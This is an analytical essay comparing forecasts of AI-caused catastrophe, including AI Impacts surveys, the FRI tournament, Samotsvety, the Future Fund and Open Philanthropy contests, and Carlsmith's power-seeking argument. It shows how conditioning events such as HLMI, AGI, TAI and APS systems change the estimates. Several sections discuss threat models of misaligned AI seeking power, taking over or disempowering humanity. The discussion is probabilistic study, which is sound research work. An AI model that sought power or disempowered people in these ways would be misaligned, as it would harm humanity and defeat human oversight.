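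The outcomes also differ between the questions. The extinction questions explicitly include permanent disempowerment, but the conditional question gives only extinction as an example of "extremely bad". A respondent who pictures humans living comfortably under AI rule might count that as disempowerment in the extinction questions and as "on balance bad" in the conditional one. "On balance bad" received a mean of 18%, so moving even part of that to "extremely bad" would close the gap. Grace acknowledges that it isn't entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind, and that some mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments.

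The answer format may have had the largest effect. A respondent with no idea what to expect can type 50% into a single box. With five outcomes that must add up to 100%, the same person might give 20% to each, including "extremely bad". This would mostly reduce the very high answers, which affect the mean much more than the median. The results fit that pattern, since both medians are 5% while the mean is 9% with five outcomes and 16.2% with a single box.

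The extinction question also came at the end of the survey, after other questions about AI's effects, which might have made danger easier to imagine. Differences between the people who answered are a weaker explanation. Almost everyone answered the conditional question, and the software assigned the three extinction questions at random, so each group should closely resemble the whole sample.

Answers to the extinction questions show a similar inconsistency, even without a conditioning event. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than the general outcome. But the loss-of-control question received a higher median and mean. Describing a specific cause may make a catastrophe seem more likely. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions.

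Wording can have far larger effects than these. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which members of the public saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who were asked in the usual way. Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer "5%" mean something so small, because many others in the sample answered 10% or 50%, and those answers would also need explaining.

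HLMI also covers a wide range of futures. In another question, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years. Suppose someone shares the 60% estimate, puts the risk of catastrophe given HLMI at 5%, and thinks only vastly superhuman AI arriving within those thirty years could cause one. That person would answer 5% if AI Impacts asked about the risk given HLMI, and about 8% (5% / 60%) if it asked about the risk given such AI.

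### What the arrival date does to the overall risk

AI Impacts did not ask about catastrophe conditional on FAOL, so its survey cannot show whether researchers consider FAOL more or less dangerous than HLMI. Holding the danger fixed still shows how much the result depends on which of the two arrival dates is used.

Adamczewski marks three points on each averaged curve. HLMI has a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. FAOL has a 20% chance by 2051, 50% by 2110 (slightly earlier than in the original analysis) and 80% only by 2843. Straight lines between these points give rough probabilities for 2050 and 2100, which can then be multiplied by the mean conditional risk of 9%:

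| Deadline | Chance of HLMI | Chance of FAOL | Risk through HLMI | Risk through FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 51% | 20% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| 2100 | 75% | 45% | 6.8% | 4.1% |

The result for 2100 is about two-thirds higher with HLMI than with FAOL, and the result for 2050 is about two and a half times as high. Both calculations use the same conditional risk, and the two events are defined in nearly the same way. With the median conditional risk of 5%, the results for 2100 would be 3.8% with HLMI and 2.3% with FAOL, a smaller gap in percentage points but the same ratio.

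To reach the same 6.8% through FAOL, the risk given FAOL would have to be 15% instead of 9%. That is possible if respondents thought of FAOL as a later, more extreme stage of automation in which people have lost all their economic power. They may instead have thought of it as a slow, well-managed transition with a risk below 9%.

These products leave out the risk of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen, so they are not forecasts of the total risk. The 9% also covers HLMI arriving at any date, and the risk may be higher if it arrives earlier. The HLMI forecasts assume no major disruption of science, so they somewhat overstate the chances of arrival. If there were a 10% chance of a disruption that always prevented HLMI, the 75% would fall to 67.5% and the product to 6.1%.

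Respondents who directly estimated the probability of catastrophe within 100 years gave a mean of 14.4%, more than twice the 6.8% product for HLMI by 2100. The 23-year difference in deadlines can explain little of this gap, because the product would be only 9% even if HLMI were certain to arrive. In this survey, asking about catastrophe directly changes the estimate more than replacing HLMI with FAOL does.

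### Earlier surveys and other samples

The conditional question has barely changed since 2016. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023.

The mean was less stable, falling from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2022 survey covered only authors from NeurIPS and ICML, but in 2023 this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so the wider invitation probably didn't cause the drop. Over the same period, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, which raises the overall risk by 2060, but the lower mean more than offset this. The chance of HLMI by 2060 multiplied by the mean fell from 7% with the 2022 answers (50% × 14%) to about 5%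 with the 2023 answers (56% × 9%).

Baobao Zhang and colleagues got a lower figure from a similar group in 2019. They invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. According to *Thousands of AI Authors*, their median probability was 2% for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI and 20% for an extremely good one. But AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, which means much of their data isn't directly comparable. The lower figure might be due to differences in the respondents, the year or the event they were asked about.

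Invited conference authors may also differ from people who seek out AI forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes an AI Digest survey that asked people to predict AI progress over the coming year. Epoch AI describes the survey as tracking something like the "AI 2027 worldview", in which automating AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and then to a range of dangers for humanity. Forecasters drawn to such a survey are likely to be much more worried than the average conference author.

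The AI Impacts sample hints at how much this kind of interest matters. On the extinction questions, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worry may lead them to think about it. Either way, if enthusiasts answer one survey about AGI and conference authors answer another about HLMI, their answers will differ partly because the groups differ.

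## Forecasting panels asked about AGI and transformative AI

Unlike AI Impacts, a few forecasting panels have asked the same people about catastrophe under more than one condition. This is closer to a controlled test, because differences between the answers can't come from differences between the people.

### The tournament and its follow-up survey

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated various risks to humanity, debated them in teams and revised their answers. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the Institute rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's forecasts.

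The tournament's questions about extinction from AI set no condition. Between November 2022 and February 2023, many participants also answered a follow-up survey, this time without teams or rewards for accuracy. It asked them to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070, and separately that TAI had. It used a version of the Future Fund's definition of AGI, and for TAI the test of 15% growth in world GDP. Hadshar gives the median answers:

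| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% (21 people) |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% (23 people) |
| By 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% (23 people) |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% (23 people) |
| By 2200, given TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% (23 people) |

The superforecasters' median probability for 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI would be developed, and the experts' tripled. When they assumed transformative AI instead, the superforecasters' median rose by the same factor, but the experts' rose by only 50%.

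The unconditional figures cover only participants who also took the follow-up survey. In the full tournament, the medians were higher, at 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The experts' survey figure assuming TAI was also 3%, so comparing it with the full-tournament median would suggest that the assumption did not change their forecasts.

The wording also changed. The tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. The follow-up survey asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming a cause. If AGI arrived in 2060 and an unrelated pandemic killed everyone in 2090, that would count in the survey but not in the tournament's question about AI.

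This might explain much of the increase. The medians given AGI are the same as the tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 from all causes, the 1% and 6% reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. If participants took the survey question literally, assuming AGI may not have changed their estimate of the total risk. Many probably thought mainly of AI, because the question began with it, but the published medians can't show how many. The match for experts may also be a coincidence, since the all-cause forecast wasn't limited to AI specialists.

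Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' probability of extinction given AGI, but raised the experts' only from 6% to 7%. The experts' median answers therefore put most of the risk before 2100, while the superforecasters' put two-thirds of it after.

### Why experts distinguished AGI from rapid growth

Experts thought extinction by 2100 was twice as likely given AGI as given TAI, while superforecasters gave the same probability for both. The experts' estimates may have differed because they expected some catastrophes to happen before the economy grew fast enough to meet the definition of TAI.

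The experts' other answers fit this explanation. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave AGI a 20% chance by 2070 and TAI a 15% chance. Suppose one person held these views and thought that TAI always came with AGI. Three-quarters of her AGI futures would then include the growth, and the rule for nested events would give the risk in the others:

6% = 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 15%

She would therefore consider AGI five times as dangerous without rapid growth as with it. This could be because a catastrophe would prevent growth. Rapid growth could also be a sign that people still control the economy and that AI is doing useful work for them. The calculation is approximate, because the growth could have a cause other than AI.

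The superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and TAI a 3.8% chance. They put the risk at 1% given either event, so the same calculation gives a 1% risk for AGI without rapid growth. Perhaps they thought that rapid growth made no difference to the danger, or that any catastrophe would come much later. They may also have used 1% in both cases as a round number for something very unlikely.

The experts' result may also be partly luck. The median of 23 answers is the 12th in order. If eleven experts answered 3% or less for AGI and the other twelve gave answers starting at 6%, the median would be 6%. If just one of those twelve then answered 3% for TAI, and everyone else repeated their AGI answer, the median would fall to 3%.

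### Checking the answers against each other

Someone who gives a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and a 6% chance given AGI by 2070, can't consistently give AGI more than a one-third chance of arriving by 2070. At one-third, futures with AGI already account for the whole 2%. This is the earlier upper limit on P(C|E), rearranged:

P(E) ≤ P(C) / P(C|E)

The superforecasters' medians of 0.225% and 1% give a limit of 22.5%. Experts gave AGI a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 13%, so both groups are within their limits, as they are for TAI.

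The same numbers give the risk in futures where the event hasn't happened by 2070:

| Group and event | Chance of event | Risk given event | Overall risk | Implied risk without event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, AGI | 20% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Experts, TAI | 15% | 3% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Superforecasters, AGI | 13% | 1% | 0.225% | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters, TAI | 3.8% | 1% | 0.225% | 0.19% |

The product shortcut would miss about 40% of the overall risk for both groups if the event is AGI, and more than three-quarters if it is TAI.

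These calculations assume that both questions were about extinction caused by AI. If two percentage points of the experts' 6% came from other causes, the risk of extinction from AI given AGI would be 4%, and the upper limit on the chance of AGI would rise from one-third to one-half.

The check can fail if the chance of AGI comes from a question that defines AGI differently. Tournament participants estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median AI expert gave this a 46% chance by 2050, well above the one-third limit for 2070, although only five AI experts answered.

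Forecasters also estimated when a single AI system would pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to tell it apart from a human. The superforecasters' median date was 2060. If they gave such a system at least a 50% chance of existing by 2070, and put the overall extinction risk at 0.225%, then the extinction risk they assigned given that system can be at most 0.45%. Their 1% figure is therefore not their estimate of the risk given AI that can pass for a human.

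### Medians that break the rule

As with LEAP's scenarios, each median can come from a different person, so a group's medians can fail the check even if every member is consistent. In this example, the risk without AGI is zero:

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI | Risk given AGI | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 1% |

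The median forecast is 1% for overall risk and 10% for risk given AGI, so the chance of AGI should be at most 10%, but the median forecast for AGI is 50%.

Multiplying the column averages overstates the average overall risk. The average chance of AGI is about 38% and the average risk given AGI is about 10%. Their product is about 4%, but the average overall risk is 2.2%, because the forecaster who considers AGI most dangerous also considers it least likely.

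One way to get consistent group figures is to average each person's probability that both AGI and catastrophe happen, then divide by the average probability of AGI. Here that gives 2.2% / 38.3%, or about 5.7%. This method gives more weight to the conditional estimates of people who think AGI is more likely, so B's 20% has little effect on the result.

Passing the check is also weak evidence of consistency. The follow-up survey's medians could pass even if some of the 23 experts contradicted themselves.

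### When the condition explains little

Without a condition, the median AI expert's estimate of extinction risk is about nine times the median superforecaster's. When both groups assume AGI, the ratio falls only to six, so most of the disagreement is not about whether AGI will arrive. A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 0.225% and the chance of AGI at 13% can't consistently put the risk given AGI above about 1.7%.

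The tournament teams' written explanations suggest other reasons for low estimates. Hadshar describes arguments for doubting extinction even if AGI exists: people would defend themselves, killing all but 5,000 of them would be extremely difficult, and AI would have little reason to hunt down remote communities.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned. They spent eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. By the end, the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's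 was 20%.

These estimates remain far apart even if we assume that such AI arrives. Someone with the skeptics' medians must put the risk given such AI at 0.13% at most, while someone with the concerned group's medians must put it between about 9% and 23%.

A stricter conditioning event might better separate the two kinds of disagreement. The Institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many tasks would still require humans. If both groups had to assume AI displaced humans in this way by 2100, the skeptics might give a much higher probability of catastrophe.

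The 2022 forecasts of AI's arrival are also out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the tournament's short-term predictions with what happened. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that level in 2025.

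These mistakes were mainly about the speed of progress, so they are more of a reason to revise the chance of AGI than the risk given AGI. If a superforecaster raised the chance of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 60% but kept the same estimates of risk with and without it, the overall risk would rise from 0.225% to about 0.64%. The Institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and views about long-term risks, so the results so far aren't enough to tell which group's conditional estimates are better.

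### Samotsvety's forecasts

The 2022 forecasts by the forecasting group Samotsvety are harder to use as a test of the conditioning event's effect because the questions differ in more than the condition. Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe" and, given AGI by 2070, a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI.

The 25% excludes only futures in which some catastrophe happens before APS systems arrive, so it includes futures in which they never arrive. The 38% is conditional on AGI, covers every kind of existential catastrophe that AI could cause, and has no 2100 deadline. The member who compiled the forecasts gave most weight to misaligned takeover but considered other outcomes a significant part of the risk.

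To show how these differences could combine, we can assume two numbers that Samotsvety did not give: a 5% chance of a catastrophe before APS systems, and takeovers by 2100 making up 80% of the risk given AGI.

| Probability | Value |
|---|---|
| Takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% |
| Takeover by 2100, without that exclusion | 23.8% |
| Takeover by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 30.4% |
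| Any existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% |

In this example, conditioning on AGI adds 6.6 percentage points, and including more kinds of catastrophe and later dates adds 7.6. Attributing the whole 13-point difference to AGI would make its effect look nearly twice as large. But if takeovers by 2100 made up 95% of the risk, conditioning on AGI would account for most of the difference.

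Samotsvety's estimates of when AGI will arrive allow a rough check. It gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100, so a straight line between them gives about 52% by 2070. If the takeover risk given AGI is 30.4%, the risk without AGI by 2070 must be about 17%. This includes takeovers by AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100 and by APS systems that never count as AGI, which may explain why it seems high. If takeovers make up 95% of the risk, the 17% figure falls to about 10%.

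The group gave AGI a 73% chance by 2100 and TAI an 81% chance. The TAI question excluded earlier catastrophes, which could explain the whole gap, but individual answers differed by more. At least one member gave TAI a 99.5% chance, while nobody gave AGI more than 80%. If that member considered the two events identical, they must have put the chance of an earlier catastrophe at about 20% or more. Otherwise, they must have thought that AGI, as the Future Fund defined it, was less likely than TAI.

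Samotsvety calculated separate results for the five members who, before joining, had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. They gave 14% for takeover and 23% for existential catastrophe given AGI. The second figure is about 1.6 times the first, close to the ratio of 1.5 for all eleven members. They also gave AGI by 2100 a 77% chance, slightly higher than the full group did, so their lower risk estimates don't come from doubting that AGI will arrive this century.

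For each question, Samotsvety removed the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. For example, probabilities of 10% and 50% are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, which combine to 1 to 3, or 25%. Like medians, these averages don't have to satisfy the law of total probability, and the people removed may differ from one question to the next. Members' answers also varied widely, from 3% to 91.5% for takeover and from 4% to 98% for catastrophe given AGI.

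### How the Future Fund's 15% became 5.8%

The Future Fund used the same condition, AGI by 2070, for its 2022 contest. Beckstead put the risk of catastrophe from loss of control at 15% given that condition. He also gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. These were his own betting odds, not necessarily the whole fund's view.

The fund offered separate prizes for changing its estimates of the danger and of when AGI would arrive, so contestants could argue about one without settling the other. A convincing case that AGI would take centuries could win a prize for changing the fund's dates, even if it did not change its 15% estimate of the danger.

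The fund didn't publish an unconditional probability of catastrophe, but Hadshar lists "Future Fund, 2070, 5.8%" next to estimates from other sources. The calculation assumes that the chance of AGI rises in a straight line from 2043 to 2100. The year 2070 is 27 years into that 57-year period, which gives

P(AGI by 2070) = 20% + (27/57) × 40% = about 39%

39% × 15% = about 5.8%

The straight line is a reasonable simplification. Beckstead described his forecast as giving the present about twice as much weight as the end of the century, declining steadily in between. With that shape, AGI has about a 41% chance of arriving by 2070, and the product becomes 6.2%.

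The label "2070" is more misleading, because in Beckstead's question 2070 is the deadline for AGI, not for the catastrophe. The 5.8% is therefore the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe follows at some point. It includes, for example, scenarios in which AGI arrives in 2065 and humanity loses control of it in 2090.

It also leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070. If the 15% risk applied to all AGI arriving before 2100, the result would be 60% × 15%, or 9%. Using 2070 as the deadline instead lowers the result by more than a third, although Beckstead's opinion is the same.

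The list also contains 1.4% for the fund's "lower prize threshold", which was not anyone's forecast. It comes from multiplying the 7% risk that would have earned a prize by half of the 39% chance of AGI.

It makes more sense to compare Beckstead with the tournament's participants using probabilities conditional on AGI by 2070. The follow-up survey used nearly the same definition of AGI and the same deadline, so his 15% can be set beside the superforecasters' 1% and the AI experts' 6%. The comparison isn't exact, because Beckstead included catastrophes that people survive and set no end date, while the survey covered extinction from any cause by 2100.

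### The Open Philanthropy contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) asked contestants for the probability that humanity would "suffer an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system", given AGI by 2070. Estimates from its panel of judges ranged from about 5% to about 50%. The judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

Open Philanthropy didn't publish which judge gave which answers, so these ranges don't show any judge's overall risk estimate. The judge who gave the highest probability of AGI might also have given the lowest risk from it. If the same risk applied to AGI by 2043, one judge could give a 10% chance of AGI and a 5% risk, which would contribute 0.5% to the overall risk. Another could give 45% and 50%, which would contribute 22.5%.

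The question had no deadline for the catastrophe. One prospective contestant asked about this and planned to count only catastrophes this century. Another contestant with the same views might also count those in later centuries and report a higher probability. The contest's organizer also let contestants focus on recognizable disasters such as extinction or dystopia, instead of including every future in which humanity fails to achieve its potential.

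Entrants could write about related events, including transformative AI and human-level AI, but the probability of arrival depends on which event is chosen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argued that the contest's definition of AGI set a much higher bar than massive progress in AI. They said that neither expensive superhuman AGI nor cheap AGI with uneven abilities would meet the definition. Their forecast of less than 1% is therefore compatible with very powerful AI by 2043. Multiplying that forecast by the risk of catastrophe given AGI would omit any risk from powerful systems that fall short of the definition.

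Another entry estimated that, given AGI by 2070, the chance of existential catastrophe was about 6% from loss of control and about 12% from all AGI-related causes. The other six points came from dangers that AI makes worse while still under human control, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics. Both figures used the same conditioning event, so the doubling came entirely from including more causes.

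The entry started with forecasts from the website Metaculus, which gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% in some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible for such a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. The entry then divided by 65%, the chance of AGI by 2070 from Cotra's forecasting model, to get 26%. It estimated that humanity would never recover from about 45% of these catastrophes, which gives the final 12%.

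Dividing 17% by 65% assumes that every AI catastrophe before 2100 happens in a future where AGI arrives by 2070, so 26% is the highest risk consistent with those two numbers and may not be the best estimate. If a quarter of the catastrophes happened in futures without AGI by 2070, the risk would be about 20%, and the final estimates would be about 9% for all causes and 4% for loss of control.

The result also depends on whose estimate of the chance of AGI is used. With the tournament experts' 20% instead of 65%, the risk of an AI catastrophe given AGI would be 85%. With the superforecasters' 13%, it would be 131%, which is impossible. The Metaculus forecasters may have expected AGI sooner than the tournament's participants did, or thought that AI could kill hundreds of millions of people without AGI.

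The entry's summary calls the 12% an "overall probability", although the calculation assumes AGI by 2070. Multiplying it by the 65% chance of AGI by then gives about 8%.

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that it gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for the 2022 tournament, calling the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI. The superforecasters' 1% probability given AGI is well below the 5% at the bottom of the judges' range, but it covers only extinction by 2100, while the judges' question also included catastrophes that people survive.

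## Carlsmith's chain of premises about planning systems

Forecasting panels show how the probability of catastrophe changes with the question asked, and Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* allows a similar comparison within one person's estimate. He based his estimate on six premises about APS systems (the capable, planning, strategically aware systems described earlier) and gave each a probability. His probabilities imply a risk of 5%, 8%, 10%, 25% or 38%, depending on how many premises the reader assumes are true.

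### The six premises

All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Hard alignment | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
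| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported in April 2021 as about 5%.

Carlsmith used "incentives" broadly enough to cover companies that build APS systems only because those systems are the cheapest AI that works, just as furniture makers might use flammable wood because it is cheapest. The 20% chance that this premise is false mostly covers futures where collections of specialized systems do the valuable work without forming an APS system.

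Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He gave hard alignment a probability of only 40% because developers might need only a system that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, and they can restrict its abilities and monitor it. He also expected testing to expose many dangerous systems, which would make them less attractive to deploy.

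Carlsmith gave a 35% chance of avoiding high-impact failures, partly because he expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings. Even a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from disempowering humanity, so he gave only a 40% chance that high-impact failures would go that far.

### One estimate, several conditional figures

Dividing the 5.1% by the chance that some of the premises are true gives the risk conditional on those premises:

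| What the reader assumes | Chance of that | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 5% |
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 8% |
| There are also strong incentives to build them | 52% | 10% |
| Alignment is also hard | 21% | 25% |
| High-impact failures have also occurred | 14% | 38% |

Assuming strong incentives raises the risk only from 8% to 10%, because Carlsmith already thought them likely. Assuming hard alignment as well raises it to 25%, and adding high-impact failures raises it to 38%. Feasibility and incentives are claims about technology and economics, but hard alignment is already part of the danger, and high-impact failures are themselves a disaster. Carlsmith's risk "given misaligned AI" could therefore mean either 25% or 38%, depending on whether those failures are assumed to have already happened.

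The 8% is conditional only on people being able to build APS systems at an affordable price, so it includes futures where nobody builds them or where they stay in the laboratory. Deployment first appears in the premise about high-impact failures, and Carlsmith gave no separate probability for it. If people deploy APS systems by 2070 in 60% of the futures where they are feasible, and no catastrophe of this kind happens without deployment, the risk given deployment would be about 13%.

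The catastrophe also has to happen by 2070. If APS systems became feasible in 2068, the estimate would count only catastrophes in the next two years. Carlsmith noted that either setting a later deadline or assuming that sufficiently advanced systems arrive would raise his numbers.

Carlsmith encouraged readers to substitute their own forecast for the 65%, or to use a different milestone of AI progress if they preferred. Changing the forecast is simple, but a new milestone also requires new probabilities for the other five premises. Carlsmith cited a survey of experts that gave the full automation of labor a 3% or 10% chance by 2066, depending on how the question was asked. Replacing his 65% with that 10% without changing the other probabilities would give an overall risk of 0.8%. That number would be meaningless, because the other premises describe what happens once APS systems are feasible,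 which could be decades before machines can do every job.

The chain also leaves out some catastrophes from power-seeking AI. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. A system that doesn't qualify as APS might also seek power. Carlsmith therefore considered his 5% a lower bound and would have added one or two percentage points for these cases. If all of that increase came from futures where APS systems are feasible, the risk given feasibility would rise from 8% to between 9% and 11%.

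Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. His lowest and highest values for the premises gave a range of 0.1% to 40%.

### The revision to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He left the six original probabilities in the report, so readers can't tell which of them he would have changed.

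A higher probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 can't by itself explain the increase in Carlsmith's overall estimate. Even if he had become certain of feasibility, his overall estimate would have been only 8% if he still put the risk given feasibility at 8%. He must also have come to think APS systems more dangerous, unless catastrophes outside the chain account for the rest of the increase. If he still put the probability of feasibility at 65%, an overall risk of 10% would imply a risk of about 15% given feasibility.

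Carlsmith may have revised his premise about disempowerment. He told a reviewer in writing that he was considering it because trillion-dollar failures and total disempowerment might be more closely linked than he had assumed. Raising the premise's probability from 40% to 78% would be enough to bring the overall risk to 10%, and would raise the risk given high-impact failures from 38% to 74%.

### What the reviewers assumed

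Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, gave their own probabilities for the premises and for the overall risk by 2070. They included Lifland, Kokotajlo, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad. Dividing each person's overall risk by their chance of feasible APS systems gives the risk given feasibility, provided that no catastrophe happens without such systems:

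| Person | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Overall risk | Risk given feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

Wallace's estimate of the overall risk is less than half of Carlsmith's, but his estimate of the risk if APS systems are feasible by 2070 is more than twice as high. He seems less worried only because he doubts that they will be feasible by then. Lifland and Carlsmith give the same probability of feasibility, so they disagree only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad considers APS systems more likely than Carlsmith does, but gives a 0.1% chance that alignment will be hard and a 0.5% chance of disempowerment.

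In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah worked through the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%. He later thought he had underestimated the probability of high-impact failures and raised his answer to about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate to his greater optimism about possible remedies.

Soares set out his disagreement in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He answered a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, with only three premises:

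| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Alignment is hard, given feasibility | 35% | 95% |
| Misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe, given both | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

Soares's last 95% is not separately conditioned on strong incentives or a trillion-dollar failure, so it is comparable to Carlsmith's 20% rather than the 25% or 38% from the longer chain. Their different expectations about when AI will arrive explain very little of the gap between their overall risk estimates. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for feasibility and kept his other two answers, his overall risk would be only 6%.

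Soares also used a different event: the arrival of AI that can reason long and deeply enough to, for example, design nanomachines that kill everyone. He considered his concept broader than Carlsmith's, partly because he cared less about strategic awareness. But AI that can design such machines is already extremely dangerous, which raises the risk conditional on its arrival. Soares acknowledged that switching concepts might explain some of the disagreement.

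His three answers imply a 23% chance that humanity survives, and 15 of those percentage points come from futures where such AI isn't feasible by 2070. He also said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

Kokotajlo tested Carlsmith's 5% by considering only early arrivals. He argued that APS systems had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 even on Carlsmith's views, though his own estimate was 60%. If they came that soon, he thought the risk of catastrophe would be about 50%. He cited the usual concerns about rapid progress and too little time for alignment research, and he expected governments to be no more competent than they had been during the COVID-19 pandemic. These figures give a 5% risk from early arrivals alone, so he concluded that the total by 2070 must be significantly higher.

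If APS systems that become feasible before 2035 contributed 5 percentage points of Carlsmith's 5.1% risk, only about 0.1 points would be left for those that become feasible between 2035 and 2070. On his numbers, there is a 55% chance that APS systems arrive in that later period, so the risk given such an arrival would have to be about 0.3%, which is hard to believe if the risk a few years earlier is 50%.

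Carlsmith rejected the 50% figure and so avoided the conclusion. He was less convinced that arrival by 2035 would mean rapid progress afterwards, and he expected warning accidents whether APS systems came early or late. If he gave early arrivals a 15% risk, they would contribute 1.5 percentage points, and the risk for later arrivals would be a more plausible 6.6%.

### The superforecasters' answers

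Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for superforecasters to review the report. Ten superforecasters with expertise in AI and eleven without it first answered alone, in September 2022. They then debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could update their answers a final time in May 2023. These are the final medians:

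| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Hard alignment | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the early premises more likely than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that APS systems are feasible, people have strong incentives to build them and alignment is hard, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. Their optimism comes from the later premises, because they doubted that the systems would do a trillion dollars in damage and thought it very unlikely that such damage would lead to the loss of all human power.

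Assuming APS systems are feasible doesn't bring Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' estimates closer. His estimate of the overall risk is about five times theirs, and his estimate given feasibility is about six times theirs (8% compared with 1.25%).

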